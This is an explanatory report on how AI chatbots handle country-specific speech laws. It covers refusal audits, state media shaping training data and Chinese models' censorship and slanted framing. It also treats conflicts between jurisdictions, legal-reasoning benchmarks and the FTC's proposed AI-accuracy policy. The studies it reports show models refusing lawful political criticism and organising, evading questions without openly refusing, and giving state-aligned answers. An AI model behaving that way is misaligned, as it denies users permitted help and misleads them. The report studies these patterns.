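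The limerick request did not mention a protest, and most of the models refused it less often than the flyer.

The places with restrictive speech laws are also less democratic, and protesters there face more danger of every kind. The Board accepts that it cannot identify the cause of the gap and suggests that training data, later training and company policy may all contribute.

### Caution about the user's safety

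A later experiment isolates the effect of the country better. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests about lawful, peaceful politics and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The same petition could be set in Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. Some requests were for help expressing an opinion, and others were for help organising people.

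The four American models in the experiment refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, none of those set in the United States and 0.3% of those set in the invented towns. Three of the four (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) are newer than any model the Board tested. The experiment is the closest to a retest of the Board's findings, although it covers only one restrictive country. All six companies in the Board's study have since released newer models, and no known study has repeated the full test.

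Nearly all the American models' refusals concerned organising. Across the three settings, they refused 15% of requests to organise people and 0.5% of requests to express an opinion. Because they refused almost nothing outside China, these figures imply they refused about 44% of requests to organise people in China.

Concern for the user would produce this pattern, since a person who organises a petition in Beijing takes a bigger risk than one who complains about a policy. Imitation of Chinese censorship would produce much the same pattern, because research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action.

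Requests to organise in support of the government help to separate censorship from caution as explanations for refusals. A censor who fears crowds would restrict these requests too, while an adviser worried about arrests would object to them less. Among the American models, a request to organise raised the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points if it supported the government and about 22 if it opposed it. The Chinese models in the experiment refused 53.7% of pro-government requests to organise. Caution is therefore the better explanation for the American models, at least in part.

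None of these studies tested whether the model still refuses when told that the user lives in Australia and will hand out the flyers there. If the refusals come from concern for the user, most of them should disappear in that case.

Even well-meant caution restricts speech that is legal where the user is. A model could instead write the flyer and add a warning about Thai law, which would inform a user in Bangkok without restricting one in Brisbane.

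### Company policy

A company can change how often its model refuses requests without retraining it. SpeechMap, a project that measures how far models support users' speech, gave Grok 4 Fast a low score after its release. xAI then changed its system prompt for the model and asked for a new test. The non-reasoning version fulfilled 97.9% of requests, up from 77.9%. The Board also tested that version and found no refusals of critical material, but it used the model through Microsoft's service, where the system prompt may differ.

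That makes policy a plausible reason for the gap between Grok and Claude. It is less clear which policy would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 mock Trump but not Xi. No evidence has emerged that a government applied pressure, though one could have. A policy of avoiding controversy would explain refusals about every leader, as with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed in politics. Neither policy would deliberately single out restrictive countries. Claude's different treatment of Trump and Xi may be an accident of training that nobody at Anthropic checked for.

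Osmonbekov (2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply to questions from Fortune.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model without contacting the company that makes it, because models learn from text that governments have shaped. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence through six linked studies, five of them about China.

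The researchers first examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still train on most of the material.

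Because AI companies rarely reveal what they train on, the researchers checked whether commercial models had memorised the state's wording. They gave five models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the wider Chinese web.

The researchers then took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's answer from describing China as an autocracy to describing it as a democratic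 country.

If commercial models have learned from such text, their answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers, translated into one language and unlabelled, and chose the one more favourable to the government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

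An AI judge found the same tendency in four models, from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. It also appeared with questions from real users. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the team's work with ChatGPT. When asked in English, the chatbot replied that China is not generally considered a democracy, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on how one defines democracy.

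The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Local-language answers tended to favour a country's rulers more, relative to English answers, where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest media, there was little difference or the English answers were slightly more favourable.

None of this shows what would have happened to a commercial model trained without state media. Text in Chinese might be friendlier to China for other reasons, such as patriotism. The experiment on Llama added the articles late in training, when they probably have more influence than they would in an ordinary mixture. The evidence is persuasive mainly because several different methods support the same conclusion. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments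 deliberately tried to influence AI models.

The original tests used models that are now obsolete, so the team repeated them on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the results held. *Cross-National Audit*, the new version of the country comparison, leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so its score covers only the two-thirds it answered.

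This influence depends on the user's language rather than location. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver may get a less critical account of the Communist Party than her English-speaking neighbour, although Beijing has no authority over either of them. In the Llama experiment, the effect also spread to questions in Japanese and in the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. The problem may extend well beyond China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in collections of training text. It also examines what happens when a model retrieves such articles while answering, which could affect even a model that never trained on them.

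State media explain the Board's results less well. The Board asked its questions in English, where the effect is smaller. A model that had learned official praise from its training data should also recommend supporting restrictive governments, but the models generally did the opposite. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting the authorities of a restrictive place and nearly always cited human rights, yet it refused 30% of requests to criticise them. Training data also wouldn't easily explain why one Gemini model refused 30% of those requests and another refused none, unless Google trained them on very different text. Later training or instructions probably matter more in these cases.

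### Chinese models abroad

The restrictions that people outside China face when using a Chinese model depend on how they use it. The Chinese company's own service can filter their requests. If they run an open-weight model themselves, they face only the limits in its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

How users access a model can affect which questions it answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found an example by accident while testing models on questions about company reports. The Chinese company Moonshot's own interface to its model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when the researchers sent them to the same Moonshot system through an intermediary. The restriction was therefore in the interface and not in the weights.

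Eight of the 20 concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Another six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. A filter that seems to exist for Chinese politics could block answers about a Japanese games company for an analyst in London who uses Moonshot's interface.

The filter explains only part of the problem with a newer model, Kimi K3. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how 19 models handled requests to work with political claims, including claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests than for harmless ones. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests, which can account for at most 27.5 of those points. The rest presumably came from the model or from instructions that Moonshot gives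 it. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

Researchers can test a model's published files to find out what is in the weights. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 politically sensitive images and related questions, and collected 21,708 responses. They measured refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the Chinese government's account, such as calling the detention camps in Xinjiang vocational training centres.

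The Chinese models used such framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the two others, depending on which AI judge assessed the answers. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such framing in every model, including the non-Chinese ones, which fits the *Nature* study. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing increased. The generations also differ in size and design, so the trend may not reflect a deliberate choice. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a similar shift using far fewer questions. Qwen3.5-9B refused none of the paper's 16 sensitive questions about China, but its answers were heavily slanted.

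In one respect, a slanted answer is worse for a user abroad than a refusal. A user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who asks about an old photograph and gets a fluent but false description has no reason to do so.

Liu and colleagues, who also tested four Chinese models, found something similar in text. The models refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in the United States. Kimi K2.6 gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Refusals in English were mostly open, but 23% of the political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. The experiment could not show whether this behavior came from the models' weights or from the hosted services.

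Older Chinese models also answer differently depending on the language. NIST, the American government's standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A company that tests a Chinese model only in English may therefore miss many of the talking points its Chinese-speaking customers will read.

The link to Chinese law is more direct here than for Claude or Gemini, since China requires its companies to restrict political content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* therefore treats the restrictions as government-mandated. But the law does not determine how broadly each company applies them, and Liu and colleagues found that the models also refused 42% of requests for criticism that involved no organising. Three of the four could reliably tell such criticism from organising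 when asked to classify it, so the extra refusals did not come from an inability to distinguish the two and may simply reflect caution by developers.

Users of open-weight models can try to remove these limits. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have edited the weights of DeepSeek-R1 so that it answers political questions and still performs about as well on other tasks. Another method is distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one described evidence that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type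 facilities".

CTGT tested only one pair of models and built the new one for financial reasoning, so its training examples may have contained little political material for it to learn from. In earlier research, the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 did carry over to models distilled from it, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A business that builds on a Chinese model therefore needs to test its own version in each language its customers use.

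## Can one model obey conflicting laws?

A Chinese model that avoids topics Beijing forbids, even when the user is in London, applies one country's speech rules everywhere. A provider could instead look for responses that are lawful in every country it serves, but these may not exist, depending on how the laws overlap.

Let q be a request, j a jurisdiction, and A_j(q) the set of responses to q that are lawful in j. A response means everything the user receives, so a picture with a label and the same picture without one are different responses. A refusal is a response too. A provider that serves n jurisdictions can give everyone the same response only if their sets share at least one member:

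A_1(q) ∩ A_2(q) ∩ … ∩ A_n(q) ≠ ∅

### When laws only forbid

If every country's law only forbids certain responses, refusing is lawful everywhere, so the countries' sets of lawful responses always overlap. A provider can therefore comply with all the laws through a strictest-rule policy, which applies the most restrictive country's rule to users everywhere.

Suppose users in California, Germany and South Korea each ask for a campaign video that mocks a candidate, two weeks before a vote in their own country. The table shows the likely status of four responses, assuming none makes a false claim about the candidate.

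| Response | California | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic video without a label | Lawful | Risky | Unlawful |
| Realistic video labelled as satire | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Obvious cartoon | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Refusal | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The three sets share the cartoon and the refusal, so the provider could draw everyone a cartoon. That would be overblocking, because the Californian would lose two versions of the video that are legal in California. If the provider also served China, the sets would probably share only the refusal.

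South Korea is the strictest country in this example because everything it allows is also lawful in the other two. Often, though, no single country is strictest. For example, Thailand bans insults to its king and Germany bans public Holocaust denial, and neither ban covers what the other does. A provider that wants one policy for both countries has to include both bans, which makes the policy stricter than either country's law. *Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (2026) does the same for overlapping privacy laws by dividing their requirements into five dimensions and taking the strictest level on each, whichever law it comes from.

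If a model applies every country's bans to all users, the share of lawful requests it refuses depends on how much the bans overlap. Suppose that 20 countries each ban 0.5% of requests, and that users everywhere ask for similar things. If every country bans something different, the model refuses 10% of requests, including 9.5% that the user's own country permits. If all 20 ban the same things, it refuses only 0.5%, none of them lawful. Bans on realistic child sexual abuse material are nearly the same across countries, while bans on political speech mostly differ.

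Some compliance experts recommend the strict approach in general. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for organisations that face overlapping AI rules in Canada, advises them to meet every requirement that might apply. It argues that most Canadian requirements add to one another without conflicting, and that meeting them all costs less than working out exactly which ones are binding. That is a good argument for audits and record-keeping, because the organisation itself pays for any measure it didn't need. It is weaker for speech rules, because an unnecessary restriction denies users content they could lawfully receive.

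### When one law requires what another forbids

Refusing to answer is not a safe choice when a law requires an answer. Maps of disputed land are a useful example. Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Whose Truth?* that Google Maps already draws different borders depending on where the user is.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, claim the same valley, and a third, Westland, takes no position. A user asks for a map of the region.

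- Northland requires map services to show the valley as part of Northland. Its set contains only that map.
- Southland forbids that map. Its set contains a map that gives the valley to Southland, a map with a dotted border, and a refusal.
- Westland has no rule, so its set contains all four responses.

No output is legal in both Northland and Southland, so the provider must show a different map in each country or leave one of them. If Northland only forbade maps that gave the valley to Southland, the provider could refuse in both countries or draw the dotted border. Two opposing bans are therefore easier to satisfy than one ban and one duty. A duty doesn't create a conflict by itself, however. A provider can put the EU's hidden mark and India's visible label on the same video, since neither law forbids what the other requires.

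Two countries' rules can also conflict when each request, taken alone, has a response that both allow. China's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions allows 15 refusals in a sample of 300. Suppose another country bans the only answers that China accepts to 30 of those questions. The model could refuse any one of the 30 and comply with both countries' rules. But if it refused all 30, its refusal rate would be 10%, which is over China's limit.

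### When two states claim the same conversation

Geofencing solves the map problem by showing users in Northland and Southland different maps. It fails if both states claim authority over the same conversation.

Suppose a girl in Southland attends an online school run by Northland. Northland's law on maps covers the software its schools use, wherever the pupils are, and Southland's covers anything shown on its territory. The provider is based in Westland, which has authority over the company but no rule on maps. The provider knows exactly where the girl is, but it can send her only one response, and no response complies with both laws. Her location establishes that Southland's law applies, but Northland's law still applies too.

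Lawyers have long chosen between two countries' laws, mostly in private disputes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) stresses that which court can hear a case is a separate question from which law governs it. For example, a Dutch court can apply French law to a contract dispute. But courts do not normally enforce another country's criminal law or censorship rules, so the courts of Northland and Southland would each apply their own country's map law.

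Even in private disputes, it can be hard to decide which country's law applies. According to *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026), EU and Japanese law both let the parties to a contract choose the law that governs it. For harm outside a contract, both systems rely mainly on a physical place, which is hard to identify when a cloud service moves data across borders. A person shown in a deepfake usually has no contract with the provider, so their claim would usually fall under this second rule.

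*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building AI systems that follow the law. It notes that the law a system should obey could depend on the location of its servers, its developer, the company that deploys it, its user, or the people its actions affect. The survey leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which location counts. It suggests that a system could combine location data with account details and contracts, then look up the rules in a regularly updated database. It also calls for tests of whether systems identify the right jurisdiction.

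### Which country's rules do chatbots assume?

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules models assume when nobody names a country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. They sent each prompt to four American and three Chinese models under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator recorded the assumed country for all 2,520 responses. A second person checked 150 and agreed on 83%.

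When the models had to give one answer, they assumed American rules in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern. The Chinese models assumed American rules in 81% of their responses to English prompts under this condition, so the language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based.

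The models were more careful without that instruction. With no system prompt, the American models assumed US rules in 29% of their English responses, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. In Chinese, the same models assumed China's rules 43% of the time.

The single-answer condition exaggerates the problem, since few users tell a chatbot not to mention a second country. The prompts also read like headings, whereas people with a real problem often reveal where they live. The companies' services may add hidden instructions too, so the audit cannot show that language alone caused the difference. But the mistake does happen in practice, as in a report Wang and Suresh cite from the 2026 tax season that Canadian accountants had to correct AI advice based on American tax rules.

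The audit recommends that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers. A provider that already looks up each user's country could give the model that information. This would help a Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance, but she could get the wrong country's rules if she were asking for her mother in Shanghai.

### How well do models know each country's law?

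A model can identify the right country and still get its law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how often this happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They turned 100 posts from a legal-advice forum on Reddit into short scenarios about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that pointed to a particular place. They then set each scenario in all three cities and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for an answer, the legal provision behind it and a summary of that provision.

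The researchers ran each request ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 responses (100 × 3 × 3) to check. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the models' summaries.

| City | Responses with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models rarely invented a whole statute and more often misdescribed a real one. They did worst on local law. All 32 responses that relied on the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error, compared with 39% of the 33 that relied on Australia's national employment act. Curran and colleagues suggest that models may learn less about smaller jurisdictions because less text about their laws is online. The study's scenarios also came from a largely American forum, which may have favoured Los Angeles.

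These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from late 2024. They also overstate how often a user would have received wrong advice, because the lawyers scored strictly. For example, they recorded a minor error when one model correctly said that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days but cited the wrong subsection.

Newer models do much better when a question names one country. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that apply Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership, and the model must decide whether the contract is valid. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of the single-country questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 98.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro all of them.

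The models did worse at telling the three countries' laws apart. In another task, they received a list of legal conclusions and had to match one to each country. Claude matched all three correctly in 86.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini in 40.5%. A model that confuses the countries' laws could apply a German ban to a user in California, even if it can state both laws correctly.

The test included a question only if three AI models, including GPT-5.5, agreed on its answer, which probably removed many hard questions and raised the single-country scores. This filter also makes GPT-5.6's poor matching score surprising. That model was right about each country only about half the time, so when it failed it usually got all three wrong. Trouble with the answer format might partly explain this. The questions cover contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, so the scores are weak evidence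 of how models handle laws on insults or deepfakes.

Models perform best when given the relevant law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A driver had injured his passenger, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which capped part of her damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would give her the full $750,000. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court instead had to apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute, which the experiment took to be the state where both people lived.

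GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. The judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. The older GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case but wrong in every Wyoming case.

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test allows only one answer, so some of the judges may have been using their discretion. The result for GPT-5 is still encouraging for a provider that wants its model to follow local law. But GPT-5 had the name of the court, the established facts, both sides' arguments and the full legal texts. A chatbot that receives a one-line request for a picture has none of this unless the provider supplies it.

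### Twenty models against China's content rules

The Chinese benchmark by Cui and colleagues comes closest to testing models on a law about what they may generate. The researchers asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 of the questions from an existing safety test and wrote the other 203 about China's constitution. Three AI judges voted on whether each response complied with Chinese rules and, separately, whether it was a refusal. In a sample of 249 responses, the judges' verdicts on compliance matched those of legal experts 98.8% of the time.

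Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the benchmark's threshold for compliance. Claude 4.5 complied in 98.3% of cases, slightly more often than Alibaba's Qwen3 (98.0%). GPT-5.1 complied in 95.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 84.2%. The lowest of the ten scores reported in detail was 73.2%, for Yi-34B, a Chinese model released before China's current requirements.

A refusal can count as compliant, so a cautious model can score well without knowing any Chinese law. Claude's score therefore does not mean that Anthropic trained it to follow Chinese law. Some of the six categories, such as discrimination and commercial violations, also cover content that many countries restrict. The lawful responses to those questions overlap heavily across countries, so one careful model can satisfy several countries' laws. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on the constitution and "core socialist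 values", where the overlap is smaller. At 98.3% compliance, about 39 of Claude's responses still broke the rules.

In a further test, Cui and colleagues gave ten models the full text of the constitution and told them to base their answers on it. Another model judged whether the answers applied the constitution's principles to the situation. GPT-5.1 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98%, but Llama 3.1 70B scored only 39% and a small DeepSeek model 30%. Models that did well here also tended to comply more often in the main test. The researchers take this as a sign that the constitution may underlie the other rules. A simpler explanation is that more capable models did better at both tasks.

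### Geo-alignment

Another approach compares a model's answers with what is appropriate in each place. Janowicz and colleagues call this geo-alignment and define it with two probability distributions. For a request q and a geographic context g, which is a place and a time, L(o | q, g) gives the probability of each output o among locally appropriate answers. S(o | q, g) gives the probability that the AI system produces that output. The system is geo-aligned if, for every q and g,

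D(L(· | q, g), S(· | q, g)) < ε

where D measures how different the two distributions are and ε is the largest difference that people are willing to accept.

Janowicz and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Can I buy pseudoephedrine over the counter?", asked in the United States. Pseudoephedrine is a cold medicine that some places sell freely and others restrict, and sports authorities may treat it as doping. The example invents a local distribution and two systems:

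| Answer | Locally appropriate | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with an ID | 80% | 99.8% | 70% |
| It requires a prescription | 15% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Careful, it may count as doping | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |

For D, the example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It multiplies each local probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the local probability and the system's, then adds up the results. For System 2 this gives

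0.80 × ln(0.80/0.70) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.03

The same sum for System 1 is about 0.77. System 2 is therefore much better aligned, because System 1 almost never mentions the prescription or the risk to athletes.

Finding L is the hard part. Janowicz and colleagues acknowledge that regions can have vague borders or little data, that some questions are rare, and that the acceptable difference varies from one use to another. They hope to use geography to fill the gaps, since nearby places often have similar customs and rules. This may work for etiquette, but laws can change abruptly at a border. Japan and South Korea, for example, are neighbours with very different laws on sexual images.

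A deeper difficulty is deciding what "appropriate" means. The easiest way to estimate L would be to collect what people in a place usually say, but a typical answer can be false or illegal. Suppose 10% of the typical answers to a question in some country break its law. A system that copies the local distribution exactly has a divergence of zero and breaks the law in one answer out of ten. A system that gives an illegal answer only once in a thousand scores worse, with a divergence of about 0.37. A system that never gives an illegal answer has an infinite divergence, because the formula divides by zero.

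A system that matches local opinion may also repeat falsehoods. Where state media dominate the news, for example, the typical answer about a massacre may be that it never happened. The definition avoids both problems only if someone first removes the false and unlawful answers from L. Identifying those answers is most of the work, and for the unlawful ones it means working out A_j(q).

### Legal reasoning or a fixed filter?

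A provider that has settled on a country's rule can give the model the text of the law and let it judge each request, or build a filter with fixed rules. The filter always treats the same input the same way, so the provider can test it before a law takes effect, whereas a model may judge the same request differently each time. However, a filter covers only what its designers thought of. A filter for insults to the Thai king might miss a fable about a vain white elephant, which a model could recognise as mockery.

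von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, compared free legal reasoning with a mixture of the two approaches, using Germany's law against incitement to hatred. The mixed method, Rulemapping, turns the law into a tree of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question, and fixed logic combines the answers. A post is illegal only if it attacks someone in a specified way, the target belongs to a protected group, and the post could disturb the public peace. A post that calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out meets the first two conditions. By von Cossel's analysis it fails the third, because a majority in its own country does not face a realistic threat of exclusion, so the post is not a crime under this provision.

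The study used 1,000 German social media posts and counted those on which two trained lay annotators had agreed. When models judged the posts freely, only 28% to 49% of the posts they called illegal were illegal. They tended to treat offensive posts as criminal, and some flagged the mere mention of Holocaust denial, which a different part of the law covers. Adding detailed legal definitions to the prompt did not reliably help. With the rule tree, about 80% to 86% of the posts flagged by the three best models were illegal, and these models found 82% to 89% of the illegal posts.

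If a model using the tree wrongly answers "no" to one essential question, the whole test fails. GPT-5 mini found just 14% of the illegal posts with the tree, but nearly all of them when it judged freely. On a smaller set labelled by a legal expert, the best result with the tree fell to 62% of flagged posts, but that set contained only nine illegal posts. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Von Cossel works for the company behind Rulemapping.

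Building the tree took seven or eight hours of expert work, and it covers only part of one section of one country's criminal code. A provider that serves 100 countries would need many such trees and would have to update them whenever a court reinterpreted a rule. Letting a model read the law is cheaper and quicker to update, and a provider may care more about that than about the extra lawful answers this method blocks. Von Cossel proposes that the model first reason freely to find possible violations, then check them with the tree, before a human expert reviews the result.

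Decisions made with the tree are easier to challenge. If a post is blocked, the provider can show which questions the model answered "yes" to, and the person who posted it can dispute a particular answer. A model that reasons freely can also write an explanation, but the Oversight Board warned against relying on such explanations. The tree can still be biased, and much of that bias comes from the experts who choose the questions and write the guidance. Outsiders can inspect the experts' work only if the provider publishes it. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to see more of these choices, including which jurisdiction's law a system is supposed to follow.

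Their case for law-abiding AI rests largely on the legitimacy of laws that democracies make in public, so it gives much less support to a model that enforces an autocracy's ban on criticising its leaders. If a company enforces such a ban with a filter, someone there has to decide to build it, and critics can ask that person to justify the decision. If the company only tells its model to obey local law, the model may enforce the ban without anyone having considered it.

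## What happens when two governments make incompatible demands?

The closest real counterpart to the dispute between Northland and Southland is in the United States. Foreign laws require providers to block or change some output, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has warned technology companies not to censor Americans to satisfy foreign governments. The FTC also wants to treat hidden changes to a chatbot's answers as deception, even when a company makes them to comply with a US state's law.

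### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their decisions. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 to apply this test to AI.

The FTC argues that companies promise the best answer the technology allows when they use marketing such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and that consumers believe them. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency cites a figure that over 90% of users do not check AI output further. By this reasoning, a company that secretly trains its model to pursue another goal would mislead consumers.

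One of the FTC's examples is a model trained to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. Another, reported in Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, is a model that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. The theory does not cover ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits. It also exempts restrictions imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect.

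A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints the FTC statement's summary, which requires the company to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those users requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later marketing contradicts. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC leaves open whether a provider could simply state that its outputs comply with applicable law.

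The FTC also claims that its theory overrides some state laws. Under the US constitution, federal law pre-empts (displaces) state law that conflicts with it. The agency accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly pre-empt any state law, but argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

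The claim originated in the White House. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception pre-empts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the order gave the agency 90 days. The FTC took more than 200, and both its commissioners then voted to publish the proposal.

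The FTC's proposed policy statement was still a draft when the comment period closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no later step. Adopting it would not create a new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court in each case.

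### Who decides what is accurate?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), which usually want the FTC to pursue deceptive technology companies, asked it to withdraw the proposal. They compare it to an agency announcing that newspapers promise the truth, then requiring any paper that puts an ideology first to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argue that such a policy would plainly violate the First Amendment, and that the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

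They also reject the idea that a model has an unaltered, truthful state. A base model only continues text and is of little use for most tasks. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and this requires people to choose which answers to reward. Without any human judgement, there would be no chatbot whose accuracy the FTC could assess.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, add that the FTC has never policed non-commercial speech for objectivity. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Encyclopedias made even stronger promises, but the FTC pursued their publishers over sales practices, not bias in the articles. TechFreedom accepts that a chatbot would deceive its user if it recommended a product because of a hidden payment, but most answers do not sell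 anything.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, agrees with the proposal that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues goals they would not expect. But he regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes as a factual promise. He argues that the statistic about unchecked answers shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. He also finds the exemptions selective, because the FTC would act against an undisclosed equity goal but not an undisclosed safety refusal, even though both frustrate the user's request.

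Supporters emphasise how much people now depend on these systems. In its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the proposal an important step and wants it to cover hidden foreign influence too. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the executive order, wants national standards without "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer constitutional objections by saying that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

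That reply would work best when a company has made a specific promise. If a company advertises that its chatbot consults certain medical journals and the chatbot does not, a court can establish the facts without deciding what a fair answer is. The reply would work poorly for an answer about a disputed election or a religious question. Sayyed recommends limiting the policy to specific promises, which would make it far easier to defend but remove most of its political force.

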